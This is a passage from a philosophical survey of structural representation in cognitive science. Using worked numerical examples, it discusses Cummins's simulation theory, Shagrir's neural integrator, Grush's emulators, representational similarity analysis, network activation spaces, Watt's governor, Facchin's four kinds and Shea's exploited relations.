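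Another answer is to base the map on a different relation. Nearness in the cortex may have no effect, but the tendency of one cell to activate another clearly affects behaviour. Defenders cite this relation for place cells, the cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to locations. Facchin objects that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. But this objection concerns only the cells recorded so far, so it does not support Facchin's stronger conclusion that neural maps could not meet the conditions even in principle. Facchin also allows that better techniques may reveal kinds of vehicle that nobody has yet identified.

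Defenders could also stop claiming that representations have been observed. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, argues that experiments like those on MT give us reasons to prefer theories that include representations, but do not show, without relying on such theories, that representations exist. On this view, how well the theories explain behaviour matters more than whether anyone has directly observed a representation.

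A more drastic answer is that a collection of states can represent the target instead of a single vehicle, as Swoyer, Ramsey and Shea allow. The responses of a brain region could then mirror a set of stimuli even if no two responses ever occur together. Facchin objects that such a collection is an abstract set, and that a set cannot be a working part of a mechanism as a groove can. The same objection applies to a process that runs through a series of states, because each state ends before the next begins.

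## Structural simulations, in which state changes mirror the target's changes

A shop's stock computer stores one number for the mugs, and when the shop sells some of them, a smaller number replaces it. No single state of the computer shares a pattern with the shop, so any resemblance must lie in how one state follows another. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, built a theory of representation on resemblances of this sort. He asked what representation would have to be if orthodox computational theories of cognition were true. Those theories hold that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, as a conventional computer program does.

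### Representing by simulating

The theory appears in the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, which starts with an adding machine. Numbers are not physical things, so no machine can literally take in two of them and give out a third. What the machine takes in is a sequence of button presses x, and what it gives out is a display y. Call the function from presses to displays g. The machine adds because there is an interpretation I, which assigns numbers to presses and displays, such that

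g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

If we press an adding machine's buttons and interpret the display, we get the same answer as if we interpret the button presses as numbers and add them ourselves. Cummins illustrates this with London's Tower Bridge. The lower span represents the physical process, the upper span represents addition, and the towers represent the interpretation that connects them.

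Facchin puts the idea in a more general form. A system in state s receives an input i and moves to an output state o:

o = f(i, s)

Suppose the stock computer stores numbers as patterns of ones and zeros, so that 1100 stands for twelve mugs. The input i is the pattern for the number sold, and f is whatever the circuits do to the two patterns. The computer simulates the shop if

I(f(i, s)) = I(s) − I(i).

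| Input i | State s before | State o after | Mugs sold | Mugs before | Mugs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 1100 | 0111 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 0010 | 0111 | 0101 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 0100 | 0101 | 0001 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The match holds in every row, although the patterns don't look like the stock. For example, 0111 has more ones than 1100 but stands for fewer mugs.

Cummins calls this s-representation, with "s" for simulation, and regards it as a by-product of simulating. In one sense, the machine adds because it represents numbers, but Cummins thinks it more important that the machine represents numbers because it adds. If someone crossed the display's wires, the shape "5" might stand for eight. We could discover this by looking for the interpretation under which the machine still adds.

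A representation therefore depends on the processes that use it. Suppose a bug makes the stock computer subtract one mug per sale, however many the customer buys. After the first sale it holds 1011, or eleven, while seven mugs remain on the shelf. The programmer meant the pattern to represent the stock, but on this theory it does so badly or not at all, and the repair would change the program, not the patterns. Cummins thinks misrepresenting something and failing to represent it differ only in degree. This differs from the view that the stunt planner's faulty model still represented Tower Bridge. Cummins later developed a separate theory of targets.

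Cummins finds the same relation in Galileo's geometry of motion. A body moving steadily at 20 metres per second for 4 seconds covers 80 metres, and a rectangle 4 units wide and 20 units high has an area of 80. A body that accelerates evenly from rest to 20 metres per second in the same time covers 40 metres, and the triangle that is half the rectangle has an area of 40. Galileo stipulated that the areas stood for distances, but the areas succeed in representing distances only because geometry relates them as the laws of motion relate the distances.

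### Too many interpretations

Newman's argument is a problem for this theory too, because if we could interpret a machine's states however we liked, any machine would simulate almost anything. Cummins considers an attempt to read an adding machine as a multiplying machine. If we enter 2 and 2, the display shows 4, which is also their product. If we enter 1 and 3, it shows 4 again, but now we have to read it as 3. We can get the products right only by ignoring the display and doing the multiplication ourselves.

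Cummins therefore requires a "direct" interpretation, one in which the machine does the computing rather than the interpretation, but he admits he has no definition of directness. Requiring an isomorphism between the two functions would exclude multiplication, because any number multiplied by zero gives zero, and no number has a similar effect in addition. But the requirement would still allow 2π(x + y), which a simple adding machine does not compute either.

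Even direct interpretations are not unique. If every mug has one handle, the stock computer simulates the supply of handles just as well as the supply of mugs. Cummins argues that the way a system uses its states cannot single out one interpretation. A robot that collects rubbish will do equally well whether we take it to simulate its surroundings or a numerical function with the same structure. Evolution and learning respond to the robot's physical structure, which is the same on both interpretations.

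This is awkward for anyone who wants exploitation to fix what a structure represents, though exploitation works better against some rival interpretations than others. It helps separate rubbish from numbers, because moving the rubbish would change how often the robot succeeds, and nobody can move a number. Mugs and handles are harder to separate, because whoever sells one sells the other. Cummins accepts the surplus of interpretations because he thinks simulating addition explains what an adding machine does even if the machine simulates other things as well. That seems right for adding machines, but it is less satisfying for an animal that has mistaken one thing for another, where we want to know which thing its state was about.

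### Ramsey's defence of classical theories

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey used simulation to defend the classical theories that Cummins had in mind. He found two satisfactory answers to the job description challenge in these theories.

One answer comes from dividing a task into parts. A till that prices four mugs at £6 each might pass the problem to a routine that adds 6 four times. To understand how this routine contributes to the price, we have to see its input and output states as standing for numbers. Ramsey calls such states **IO-representations**.

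The other answer concerns **S-representations**, which make up a model that a system uses to reason about its target offline. Suppose seven mugs remain, and the shopkeeper wants to know whether they will cover orders for three and five. The computer can run both subtractions before anyone touches a mug, and the result will show that the shop is one mug short. This forecast is correct because subtraction changes the numbers in the same way that selling changes the stock. Ramsey argues that we can explain this success only by taking the numbers to stand for mugs. The theory's counterparts in psychology include Philip Johnson-Laird's proposal that people reason by constructing mental models.

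In defending classical theories, Ramsey also criticised their successors. Theories that draw on neural networks or recordings from neurons seemed to him to offer only detectors and dispositions. If those theories are replacing the classical ones, much of cognitive science does not need representations.

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, finds Ramsey's two labels confusing because they name two reasons for positing representations, and a single type of state might satisfy both. In the shop example, the pattern 0111 is both the output of a subtraction and part of a simulation of the shelves. Facchin goes further and calls the distinction spurious, arguing that structural simulations are representations of inputs and outputs. If so, simulation adds no new type of state to a computational theory. It can still explain why a computation is useful, since a program could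 pass numbers among its routines without matching anything outside the computer.

Sprevak raises two stronger objections. Ramsey infers that a model represents its target because the two share a structure, but his argument establishes only that the system uses a model that shares its target's structure. If two branches of the shop start with the same stock and make identical sales, each branch's computer simulates both branches equally well, yet it keeps the records of the branch whose scanner feeds it. The causal link to the scanner determines which branch the records are about, and the shared structure makes them useful.

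Sprevak also denies that explanations of this sort belong only to classical theories. Neuroscientists explain why an animal's inferences about edges succeed by assuming that activity in V1 stands for edges in the scene. This is a rather weak example of simulation, because it does not specify which changes in V1 mirror which changes in the scene.

### The memory that holds the eyes still

The philosopher Oron Shagrir gives a more detailed case in *Structural representations and the brain* (2012). He argues that computational neuroscience relies on structural representations just as classical theories do, and he draws his evidence from research on the oculomotor system, which moves the eyes.

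After the eyes jump to a new point, the muscles need a steady signal to hold them there, but the command for the jump is a brief burst that encodes velocity. A network in the brainstem and cerebellum, the **neural integrator**, converts these bursts into lasting activity. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung treats this activity as the brain's memory of eye position.

A simple equation shows how such a memory could work:

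τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I

r is the network's firing rate, measured from its level when the eyes point straight ahead, and I is the incoming velocity signal. The term −r makes the activity die away, and τ sets how quickly. The term wr is the positive feedback from the neurons exciting one another, and w is the strength of that feedback.

If w = 1, the feedback exactly replaces what is lost. The first two terms cancel, leaving τ dr/dt = I, and integrating gives

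r(t) = r(0) + (1/τ) ∫ I dt.

The network now keeps a running total of its input. Suppose τ is 0.1 seconds and the eyes move right at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, which takes them 10 degrees. If the input I is a tenth of the velocity, or 20, the firing rate r rises by 20 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 10. If the eyes then move left at the same speed for 0.03 seconds, they go back 6 degrees and the rate falls by 6. The rate ends 4 units above its starting level, and the eyes end 4 degrees to the right of where they started. While I is zero, r stays constant. Seung hypothesizes that the states in which the network can rest form a continuous line.

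Now suppose w = 0.95. The equation becomes τ dr/dt = −0.05r + I, and once the burst is over,

r(t) = r(0) e^(−0.05t/τ) = r(0) e^(−t/2), with t in seconds.

The memory decays with a time constant of 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 seconds. A rate of 10 falls to about 6.1 after one second, 3.7 after two and 1.4 after four. Without feedback, the time constant would be only 0.1 seconds, so even a leaky network prolongs the signal twentyfold. With w at 1.05, the rate would instead grow from 10 to about 27 in two seconds. Seung's account therefore needs a learning mechanism that tunes the feedback very precisely.

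The relation that the network mirrors is the one between the eyes' velocity and their position. If θ is position and v is velocity, then

θ(t) = θ(0) + ∫ v dt.

This has the same form as the equation for r when w = 1. Interpreting I as velocity and r as position therefore maps the network's state changes onto the eyes' movements. This is a closer match than a gauge would need, since a gauge only requires higher firing rates to correspond to positions further to the right.

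The difference is clearer in the leaky network, whose output drives the eye muscles. As its firing rate falls, the eyes drift back towards the centre. The rate may still match eye position throughout, but the eyes are now moving while the input is zero. The input therefore no longer matches eye velocity, and the network no longer mirrors the relation between velocity and position.

Shagrir (2014), in *The brain as a model of the world*, finds the same kind of mirroring in David Marr's theory of how vision detects edges and in a Bayesian model of causal reasoning. Shagrir (2018), in *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World*, distinguishes two benefits of assuming such mirroring. First, researchers can use facts about the surroundings to discover what a circuit computes. For example, eye-movement commands encode velocity but the muscles need a position signal, so a circuit has to integrate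 the commands. Second, the assumption explains why integration suits the task, since a circuit that squared its input instead would not hold the eyes where the last jump left them.

This is a good reply to Ramsey's claim about newer theories, because the network contains no symbols and runs no program. But eye movements may be an unusually favourable case. Cummins warns that the approach works only if we can specify in advance the function to be simulated, and doubts that we can do this for recognising faces or finding the way home. Faces have no special laws of the kind that mechanics has. The integrator also falls short of Ramsey's model in one respect. Its output moves the eyes, so it is hard to see how it could simulate a glance without causing one.

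### Emulators

Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, proposes that brains contain **emulators**, circuits that behave like the body without moving it. A brain could use an emulator to try out movements. Engineers call such circuits forward models because they run from causes to effects. When the brain's motor centres send a command to the arm, they also send a copy to the emulator, which produces a mock version of the sensations that the movement should cause. This version can arrive before the real feedback from the arm, so the motor centres can use it to adjust a movement already under way.

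Grush describes two ways to build an emulator. One is a lookup table that lists past commands with their results and finds the closest entry. The other is an "articulated" model, whose parts correspond to variables such as elbow angle and muscle tension, and affect one another as those variables do. For example, one group of neurons might fire at a rate that corresponds to elbow angle and excite another group whose rate corresponds to the arm's inertia. Grush assumes something like the articulated design but treats the choice between them as an empirical question. Either type has to adapt as limbs grow and muscles weaken.

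Predictions go wrong, so the brain also needs a way to correct them. Grush suggests that it uses something like a Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to estimate the state of a system from unreliable measurements. For a single quantity, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

Grush compares this to navigating a ship. Suppose the navigators last placed the ship 100 kilometres along a coast, and its engines should have carried it 20 kilometres since. They predict 120, but bearings taken from landmarks suggest 126. If K is 0.25, the new estimate is 121.5, and if K is 0.75, it is 124.5. A low K suits calm water and poor instruments, because the prediction is then more trustworthy than the measurement, while a high K suits strong currents and good instruments.

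The main evidence for simulation in motor control comes from a 1995 experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues. People moved a hand they could not see and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to about one second, then shrank for longer ones. Wolpert and colleagues argued that neither prediction alone nor sensation alone would produce this pattern. Early in a movement, the estimate depends almost entirely on prediction, and errors in the prediction accumulate until sensory feedback starts to correct them.

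This is good evidence that the brain combines predictions with feedback, but it does not show that an articulated model makes the predictions, because a lookup table could supply the same ones. Reed, Grubb and Winkielman (2004), in *Emulation Theory Offers Conceptual Gains but Needs Filters*, praised the theory for its precise explanations but thought it still needed a fuller account of how the brain carries out emulation.

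An emulator can also run offline. If the brain sets K to zero and blocks the command before it reaches the muscles, the emulator simulates the movement while the body stays still. Grush thinks this is what happens when people imagine moving. A rival account, confusingly called the simulation theory, holds that activity in the motor centres is enough to produce this imagery. Grush compares that to a pilot who moves the controls with neither an aircraft nor a flight simulator attached, and so gets no instrument readings. Commands to muscles and sensations from limbs are different signals, so something has to convert the commands into sensations.

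Phantom limbs offer some support. People who feel an amputated limb but cannot move it often had a period of paralysis before the amputation. Grush suggests that their emulators adapted to a limb that stayed still whatever the command. These people seem able to plan the movement but do not feel the limb move, which would be hard to explain if planning a movement were enough to imagine it. The pattern has exceptions, and Grush learned of it through a personal communication from a colleague.

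Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* tied each kind of representation to a kind of theory and set aside models based on control theory. In a 2008 review of the book, Grush argued that emulators pass Ramsey's own test even though they are quite unlike classical programs. Grush also expects the brain to use representations for some tasks and not for others. If so, no single verdict on cognitive science as a whole would be correct.

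### Whether a model needs a special format

Grush's lookup table raises the question of what makes something a model. Many philosophers would say that models are structural representations, and so differ from other representations in format. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that they differ in content instead. He draws on artificial intelligence, where researchers distinguish two forms of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards which actions to take).

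Suppose a rat has learned that the left turn at a junction leads to water and the right turn to food. A model-free learner stores only how good each turn has been, say 2 for left and 10 for right. A model-based learner stores where each turn leads:

(junction, left) → water

(junction, right) → food

The model-based learner stores the value of food and water separately. Suppose the rat eats its fill and becomes thirsty, so food is worth 1 and water is worth 8. The model-based learner can work out at once that it should turn left for water. The model-free learner has to make some trips to the right, for little reward, before its stored values change.

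On a view like Butlin's, the two lines above are a model because they concern what follows from each action, regardless of their format. We could list them in either order, and nothing in their layout matches the layout of the maze.

This is a strong reason to deny that every model is a structural map, but a weaker objection to structural simulation. Cummins requires only that a system's transitions match those of its target under an interpretation, and the list's transitions do. The learner goes from "junction" and "left" to "water", just as a rat that turns left arrives at the water. In a larger maze, the learner could use each result as the starting point for the next step and run through a whole route before moving. An articulated emulator would have more of its target's structure in its parts, but Cummins does not require that. Butlin's proposal distinguishes models from other representations,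 but it assumes that the list has content and does not explain how the list came to be about the maze, which is the question Cummins was trying to answer.

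## Structural spaces and dynamics, in which a set of states mirrors the target

A structural simulation mirrors its target through the steps from one state to the next. A set of states can also mirror a target through the distances between them, regardless of the order in which they occur. For example, if the point for lions in a network's activation space lies near the point for tigers and far from the point for lorries, the distances match the similarities among these things, even though no point resembles a lion.

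O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, base their account on this **second-order resemblance**. Two systems have it if relations within one match relations within the other, even if their members share no properties. First-order resemblance requires a shared property, such as a colour or a shape. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, reports their example of a weather map, whose lines join places with equal air pressure. Where the lines are close together, the pressure changes steeply over the ground.

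This definition is loose, since the pairing can be partial and the match needs to hold in only one direction, from the representing system to the target. The sheet with three dots also meets this definition. In a network, however, the members are whole states of a layer, which, unlike the dots, are never present at the same time.

### Faces as points

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on activation spaces. One of his main examples was a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell and a colleague had developed. Its input was the brightness of a photograph at 64 × 64 points. A **hidden layer** of 80 units lay between the input and the output. The output units gave the person's name, the person's gender and whether the picture showed a face at all. The network learned from 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures of other scenes. It then identified the same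 people correctly in 98 per cent of new photographs, and correctly classified the gender of people it had not been trained on about 80 per cent of the time.

Churchland found that the hidden layer's activation space had separate regions for faces and for other scenes. The face region had male and female parts, each containing smaller regions for individual people. The average of the points in a region is its **prototype**. A point halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to a face of ambiguous gender.

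In some early examples, Churchland treated each axis of a space as standing for a property, such as the amount of light in one band of wavelengths. The face network does not work this way, because its hidden units responded to patterns across the whole face rather than to a nose or a mouth. Churchland later held that a point's content depends on where it lies relative to the other points, whatever the axes stand for.

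### Correlating two lists of distances

We can measure how well a space matches its target by listing the distances between every pair of items in each and checking whether the two lists are correlated. In the layer with two units, the lion is at (0.7, 0.7), the tiger at (0.8, 0.6) and the lorry at (0.1, 0.2). Suppose a bus is at (0.2, 0.1), and someone who has never seen the network rates how different the items in each pair are, from 0 to 10.

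| Pair | Distance in the layer | Rated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lion and tiger | 0.14 | 1 |
| Lion and lorry | 0.78 | 9 |
| Lion and bus | 0.78 | 8 |
| Tiger and lorry | 0.81 | 9 |
| Tiger and bus | 0.78 | 8 |
| Lorry and bus | 0.14 | 3 |

Call the distances x and the ratings y, and write x̄ and ȳ for their averages. The correlation between the lists is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

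It runs from −1 to 1. Here it is 5.61 / √(0.557 × 59.3), or about 0.98, so the match is very close.

If the tiger and the lorry swap points, the layer's four points still form the same shape, but r falls to −0.47. The match therefore depends on which thing goes with which point. Newman could have invented a relation under which the swapped points matched the ratings perfectly. This method prevents that by fixing distance as the relation in advance.

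In 2008, neuroscientists introduced a version of this method for brain activity, called **representational similarity analysis**. They record a pattern of activity for each stimulus and usually take the dissimilarity of two patterns to be 1 minus their correlation. If the patterns for a face and a house correlate at 0.3, their dissimilarity is 0.7. A table of these values for every pair of stimuli is called a representational dissimilarity matrix. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) explain in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that the matrix leaves out the roles of individual neurons. Researchers can therefore compare two people, a person and a monkey, or a brain and a computer model without deciding which neuron corresponds to which.

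Rajeev Raizada and Andrew Connolly showed in 2012 how much information these matrices can hold. They used existing scans of six people's brains responding to eight categories of stimulus. They removed the labels from one person's matrix, tried all 40,320 ways of putting them back, and kept the arrangement that correlated best with the average matrix of the other five people. Townsend reports that the method restored 44 of the 48 labels correctly across the six people, whereas random guessing would get about six.

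A high correlation can still mislead, because quite different processes can produce similar distances. Suppose every animal in a set of test pictures stands on grass and every vehicle stands on tarmac. A layer that responded only to grass and a layer that responded to the animals' shapes would both put a lion near a tiger and far from a lorry. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe the method as a search for second-order isomorphism. In a later version of the paper, Dujmović and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why comparisons between primate vision and deep neural networks have given contradictory results.

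Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, are more favourable to the method, which they interpret as detecting structural correspondences. But they think it cannot fully characterise a representational mechanism by itself. In their view, such a mechanism must refer to a target, identify the target's characteristics and evaluate the information it has, for instance by checking one source against another. A matrix of dissimilarities does not show whether anything in the brain does this.

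### Comparing one space with another

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) restate their 1992 objection to Churchland. If a concept is a position in a space, two people share the concept only if they share the space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. But the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning, so it cannot assume it. Churchland's proposal that similar meanings would be enough does not help, because similarity also depends on the choice of dimensions. For example, a space with a dimension for nose width might predict which faces look alike, but one with a dimension for body weight would not.

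Cottrell and the philosopher Aarre Laakso thought that this comparison did not need matching dimensions, or even the same number of them. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell 1998), they proposed that points in two spaces represent the same things if the distances between the points are the same in both spaces. Moving, rotating or reflecting a whole space does not change these distances, and enlarging it does not change their correlation with the distances in another space.

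Laakso and Cottrell tested this idea on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and published a fuller version of the work in 2000. The data recorded how strongly each sample reflected light of different wavelengths. The researchers encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of four species. Three encodings used these readings, one as decimals, one as binary digits and one as bell-shaped patterns of activity. The fourth used only a serial number from 001 to 627 for each sample.

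For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random connections. Hidden layers trained on the same encoding correlated at more than 0.87. Across the three encodings of the readings, the correlations all exceeded 0.8. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. The others correlated with one another at 0.93 on average when they used the same encoding. They correlated at only 0.23 with the decimal inputs, so their hidden layers did not simply reproduce the distances among the readings.

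The results are weaker evidence about different sense organs, because the inputs were already similar. The decimal and bell-shaped inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The serial numbers were a harder test, although they also carried some information about colour because the samples were grouped by colour. In the second experiment, networks that learned from serial numbers correlated with networks that learned from readings at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this mainly to shorter training. Whatever the cause, networks can learn the same five colour names and still arrange the colours quite differently.

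Fodor and Lepore replied that the experiment compared the wrong spaces. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as hardness. A position along that dimension amounts to a belief about how hard something is. Similar neural spaces would show that creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but the original problem was how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. Two people might agree that rocks are hard, heavy and dark, but one might also think rocks are alive. Their concepts of a rock would match on three dimensions, yet it is far from clear that the concepts would be similar.

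Part of this reply does not apply to Churchland's later view, which does not assign a property to each axis. But Fodor and Lepore are right that the correlations do not show that distances determine meaning, because Laakso and Cottrell assumed this before measuring the distances. Their networks also learned the same five categories from the same samples, so the experiment did not test what happens when two minds divide up the world differently. Townsend partly tested this by comparing networks that had learned five hues with networks that had learned ten. The prototypes for the five shared hues had similar arrangements, with an average correlation of 0.90.

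### The dispute over classifier networks

Because two networks can match each other without matching a target, Townsend also compared networks with the Munsell system, which arranges colours according to human judgements. Its five main hues are evenly spaced around a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, neighbouring hues are 1.18 apart and all other pairs are 1.90 apart. The distances between the networks' prototypes correlated with these distances at 0.89 on average, although the networks had learned only the names of the hues and not which were neighbours. For networks that had learned ten hues, the average correlation was 0.97. Networks that sorted the same samples by lightness or saturation developed quite different spaces, so the spaces depended on the task as well as the samples.

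This evidence bears on Ramsey's view that networks of this kind contain no representations. Facchin says Ramsey was thinking mainly of three-layer networks that sort inputs into categories. Shagrir and Morgan replied that some networks simulate their targets. Facchin finds both sides partly right. Some networks run simulations, but a three-layer classifier only converts an input into a label and does not mirror the steps of any external process. Facchin thinks the better argument that classifiers contain representations is that their hidden layers form structural spaces.

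The colour networks support that defence on the match itself, but Ramsey can still ask whether the match contributes to the network's performance. Suppose an output unit labels a picture "animal" whenever the activations of the two hidden units add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.4 for both the lion and the tiger, and 0.3 for both the lorry and the bus. If the tiger moves to (1.0, 0.1), its sum is 1.1 and its label stays the same, but its distance from the lion grows from 0.14 to 0.67. The correlation with the ratings drops from 0.98 to 0.65, yet the network sorts these four pictures exactly as well as before.

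O'Brien and Opie suggest that second-order resemblance may give networks their abilities. One could defend this by pointing to new cases. If a network puts similar things close together, a new picture of a leopard will probably land near the lion and get the right label. But this requires only that pictures of the same kind land on the same side of a boundary, not that the distances between kinds match anything.

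Townsend's face networks are strong evidence that a classifier can work without such a match. All of them learned to name people from photographs and were right on 91 to 99 per cent of those withheld from training. The distances between people's prototypes correlated across networks at just over 0.8 when the networks had 80 hidden units, but at 0.07 when they had 5 to 25. The distances in the smaller networks were therefore almost unrelated from one network to another, so they could not all have matched the real similarities among the faces.

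Over all the photographs, even these smaller networks correlated at 0.83 for one set of faces and 0.74 for the other. One of the sets had eight photographs of each of ten people, which makes 3,160 pairs, 280 of them showing the same person twice. If all the networks put the photographs in these 280 pairs close together and those in the other pairs far apart, they will correlate highly even if they have nothing else in common. The colour networks pass the stricter test, since their prototypes correlated at 0.92 or more. But Townsend acknowledges that these networks do not explicitly use the relations between colours to produce their answers. A later component could use them, and researchers now look for such components in language models.

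### The motion sensor and the steam engine

The garage door's motion sensor has only two states, too few to form a pattern of distances. Its structure is in its history. Suppose cars pull up at 8.00, 8.10 and 8.45 and each waits for one minute. The sensor switches on when each car arrives and stays on for that minute. Each "on" period matches one car, and the gaps of 10 and 35 minutes between arrivals are also the gaps between the times the sensor switches on. If the sensor always reacts one second late, the gaps stay the same. If it misses the car at 8.10, the remaining periods still match the other two cars, but the record wrongly shows no car between them.

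Facchin calls this structural dynamics and argues that every detector must have it, because a state that did not come and go with its target would not detect it. This makes structural dynamics very easy to find. The motor that opens the door also runs at about 8.00, 8.10 and 8.45, and a neighbour's dog that barks at every car might bark at those times too. Matching times alone therefore do little to explain why the sensor's state should count as a representation. Facchin finds nobody who officially holds that they explain this, though one of Facchin's own earlier papers relied on the idea and Morgan may have done so too.

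In the eighteenth century, James Watt used the centrifugal governor to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the rising arms reduce the flow of steam and the engine slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

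In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that a system can control something without representing it. A computer designed for the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. It would need a symbol for the speed. The governor goes through none of these steps, and van Gelder suggested that minds might work more like the governor than like the computer.

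An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. If the arms have length l and make an angle θ with the spindle, which turns at rate ω, they settle where the effects of rotation and gravity balance:

ω² sin θ cos θ = (g / l) sin θ, so that cos θ = g / (l ω²).

With arms half a metre long, the angle is 30 degrees at about 45 turns a minute, 45 degrees at 50 turns and 60 degrees at 60 turns. Over this range, a larger angle always means a higher speed, so the angles form a structural space, like the heights of a thermometer's column. Below about 42 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down whatever the speed, so the angle can't be used to tell one speed from another.

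Van Gelder considered and rejected this reply. The formula holds only when the arms have settled. If a machine is suddenly disconnected from the engine, the engine speeds up before the heavy balls can rise, so the angle is briefly too small for the speed. The arms and the engine also affect each other continuously, and van Gelder thought this relation too subtle to describe as one thing representing another. He preferred to describe it with equations for how the angle and the speed change together.

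The philosopher William Bechtel answered that the angle stands in for the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve opens or closes accordingly. The delay is not a serious problem for this answer, since a thermometer also takes time to respond, and we say that its reading is briefly wrong rather than absent. The governor also makes better use of its structure than the colour networks do. The valve has to close further as the angle grows, and if the linkage were reversed, the engine would run faster and faster. But the arms have no use when the engine is not driving them, so the governor fails even the weak form of the condition of use in the target's absence. Whether the angle is a representation depends on whether a representation has to meet that condition, and the equations describe the governor equally well either way.

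### Whether there are really four kinds

Facchin thinks many disputes about structural representation, including the one over detectors, persist because people use the term for different things. The table sets out the four kinds Facchin distinguishes.

| Kind | What stands on the vehicle side | Types or tokens | Relation that matches | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The parts of one vehicle | One token vehicle | Any relation among the parts, such as distance | Status |
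| Structural simulation | The states of a computing process | Types | Transitions from state to state | Status, content or both, depending on the author |
| Structural space | The possible states of a graded detector or network layer | Types | Order or distance | Mainly content |
| Structural dynamics | The successive states of a detector | Tokens | Timing | Status |

Here, a type is a kind of state, such as "on", and a token is one occurrence of that state, such as the sensor being on at 8.10.

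Facchin gives several arguments that none of these kinds reduces to another. Facchin admits that the different questions in the last column are only weak evidence for this, because a theory meant to answer one question may answer another.

A better argument is that the four conceptions apply to different things. A structural simulation has to be a computing process, but neither a paper map in a drawer nor a thermometer computes anything, so maps and structural dynamics are not just varieties of simulation. Simulation is not a variety of structural dynamics either, because a simulation need not keep its target's timing. A program can, for example, simulate millions of years of evolution in an afternoon.

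Facchin goes further and says that none of the four conceptions covers only part of what another covers. This conflicts with Facchin's own definitions. Only graded detectors have structural spaces, but all detectors have structural dynamics, so everything with a structural space also has structural dynamics. A structural space is still not a kind of structural dynamics. Suppose someone shuffled the marks on a thermometer, so that each temperature had its own mark but the marks were out of order. The thermometer would lose its structural space, because a higher mark would no longer mean a higher temperature, but it would keep its structural dynamics, because its readings would still change exactly when the temperature did.

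Simulations and spaces overlap too, as Facchin accepts. The network that holds the eyes still belongs to both kinds when its feedback is exact, but a leaky one may preserve only the order. The shop's computer is the opposite case. Its transitions mirror the sales, but the number of ones in its patterns does not follow the number of mugs.

The classification is least secure within the category of structural spaces. Facchin defines these spaces by a strict order in which, of any two states, one comes before the other. This definition suits a thermometer, but hues form a circle, so none comes first. The face network's states are separated by distances in 80 dimensions and also have no single order. Facchin still counts such networks as having structural spaces, and allows that there may be more than four kinds. Ordered scales and spaces of distances may need separate treatment, because a valve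 can respond to a single angle, whereas a distance between two states can guide behaviour only if some part of the system is sensitive to both states.

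## Shea's account of exploited relations and the hippocampal map

Nicholas Shea bases his theory of content on the idea that a relation between two states matters only if some part of the system responds to it. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea (2014) observes that structures often mirror their targets although nothing uses the match, and argues that a correspondence can help to fix content only if the system uses it. He developed the theory in a 2018 book, where his main example is how rats find their way.

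### Relations that make a difference

Newman could make any two sets of the same size correspond because he was free to choose the relation. Lewis replied by admitting only natural relations. Shea instead restricts relations by what a particular system can do with them. Later stages of processing must respond to the relation between the vehicles, a requirement called **relation-sensitivity**, and the corresponding relation in the target must matter to a task that the system performs.

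Shea illustrates the first restriction with the colour of neurons. Suppose the cells that a rat uses to tell places apart happened to range from yellow to red in the same order as their places range from north to south. "Yellower than" among the cells would correspond perfectly to "north of" among the places. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the rat could not exploit this correspondence. It might exploit the order in which the cells fire, because a neuron's firing affects the neurons it connects to.

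Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so Newman could define a relation among the calls that matches this ordering. A monkey that hears the eagle call looks up without comparing that call with the other two, so this relation plays no part in its escape.

Honeybees are a harder case because the relation among their dances is obvious. The angle of a dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and its duration varies with the distance. But on the usual description, a bee watches one dance and flies off without comparing it with another. Shea therefore calls the dances an organised system of signs and denies that they are structural representations. The organisation is still useful, since a small error in a dance sends the bee only slightly off course.

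Shea also requires the relation to exist independently of the responses to it. Suppose a machine looks up each symbol in a table and carries out the action listed there. We could call two symbols "close" when their actions are similar, but that relation comes from the table, so there is no relation between the symbols themselves for the machine to exploit.

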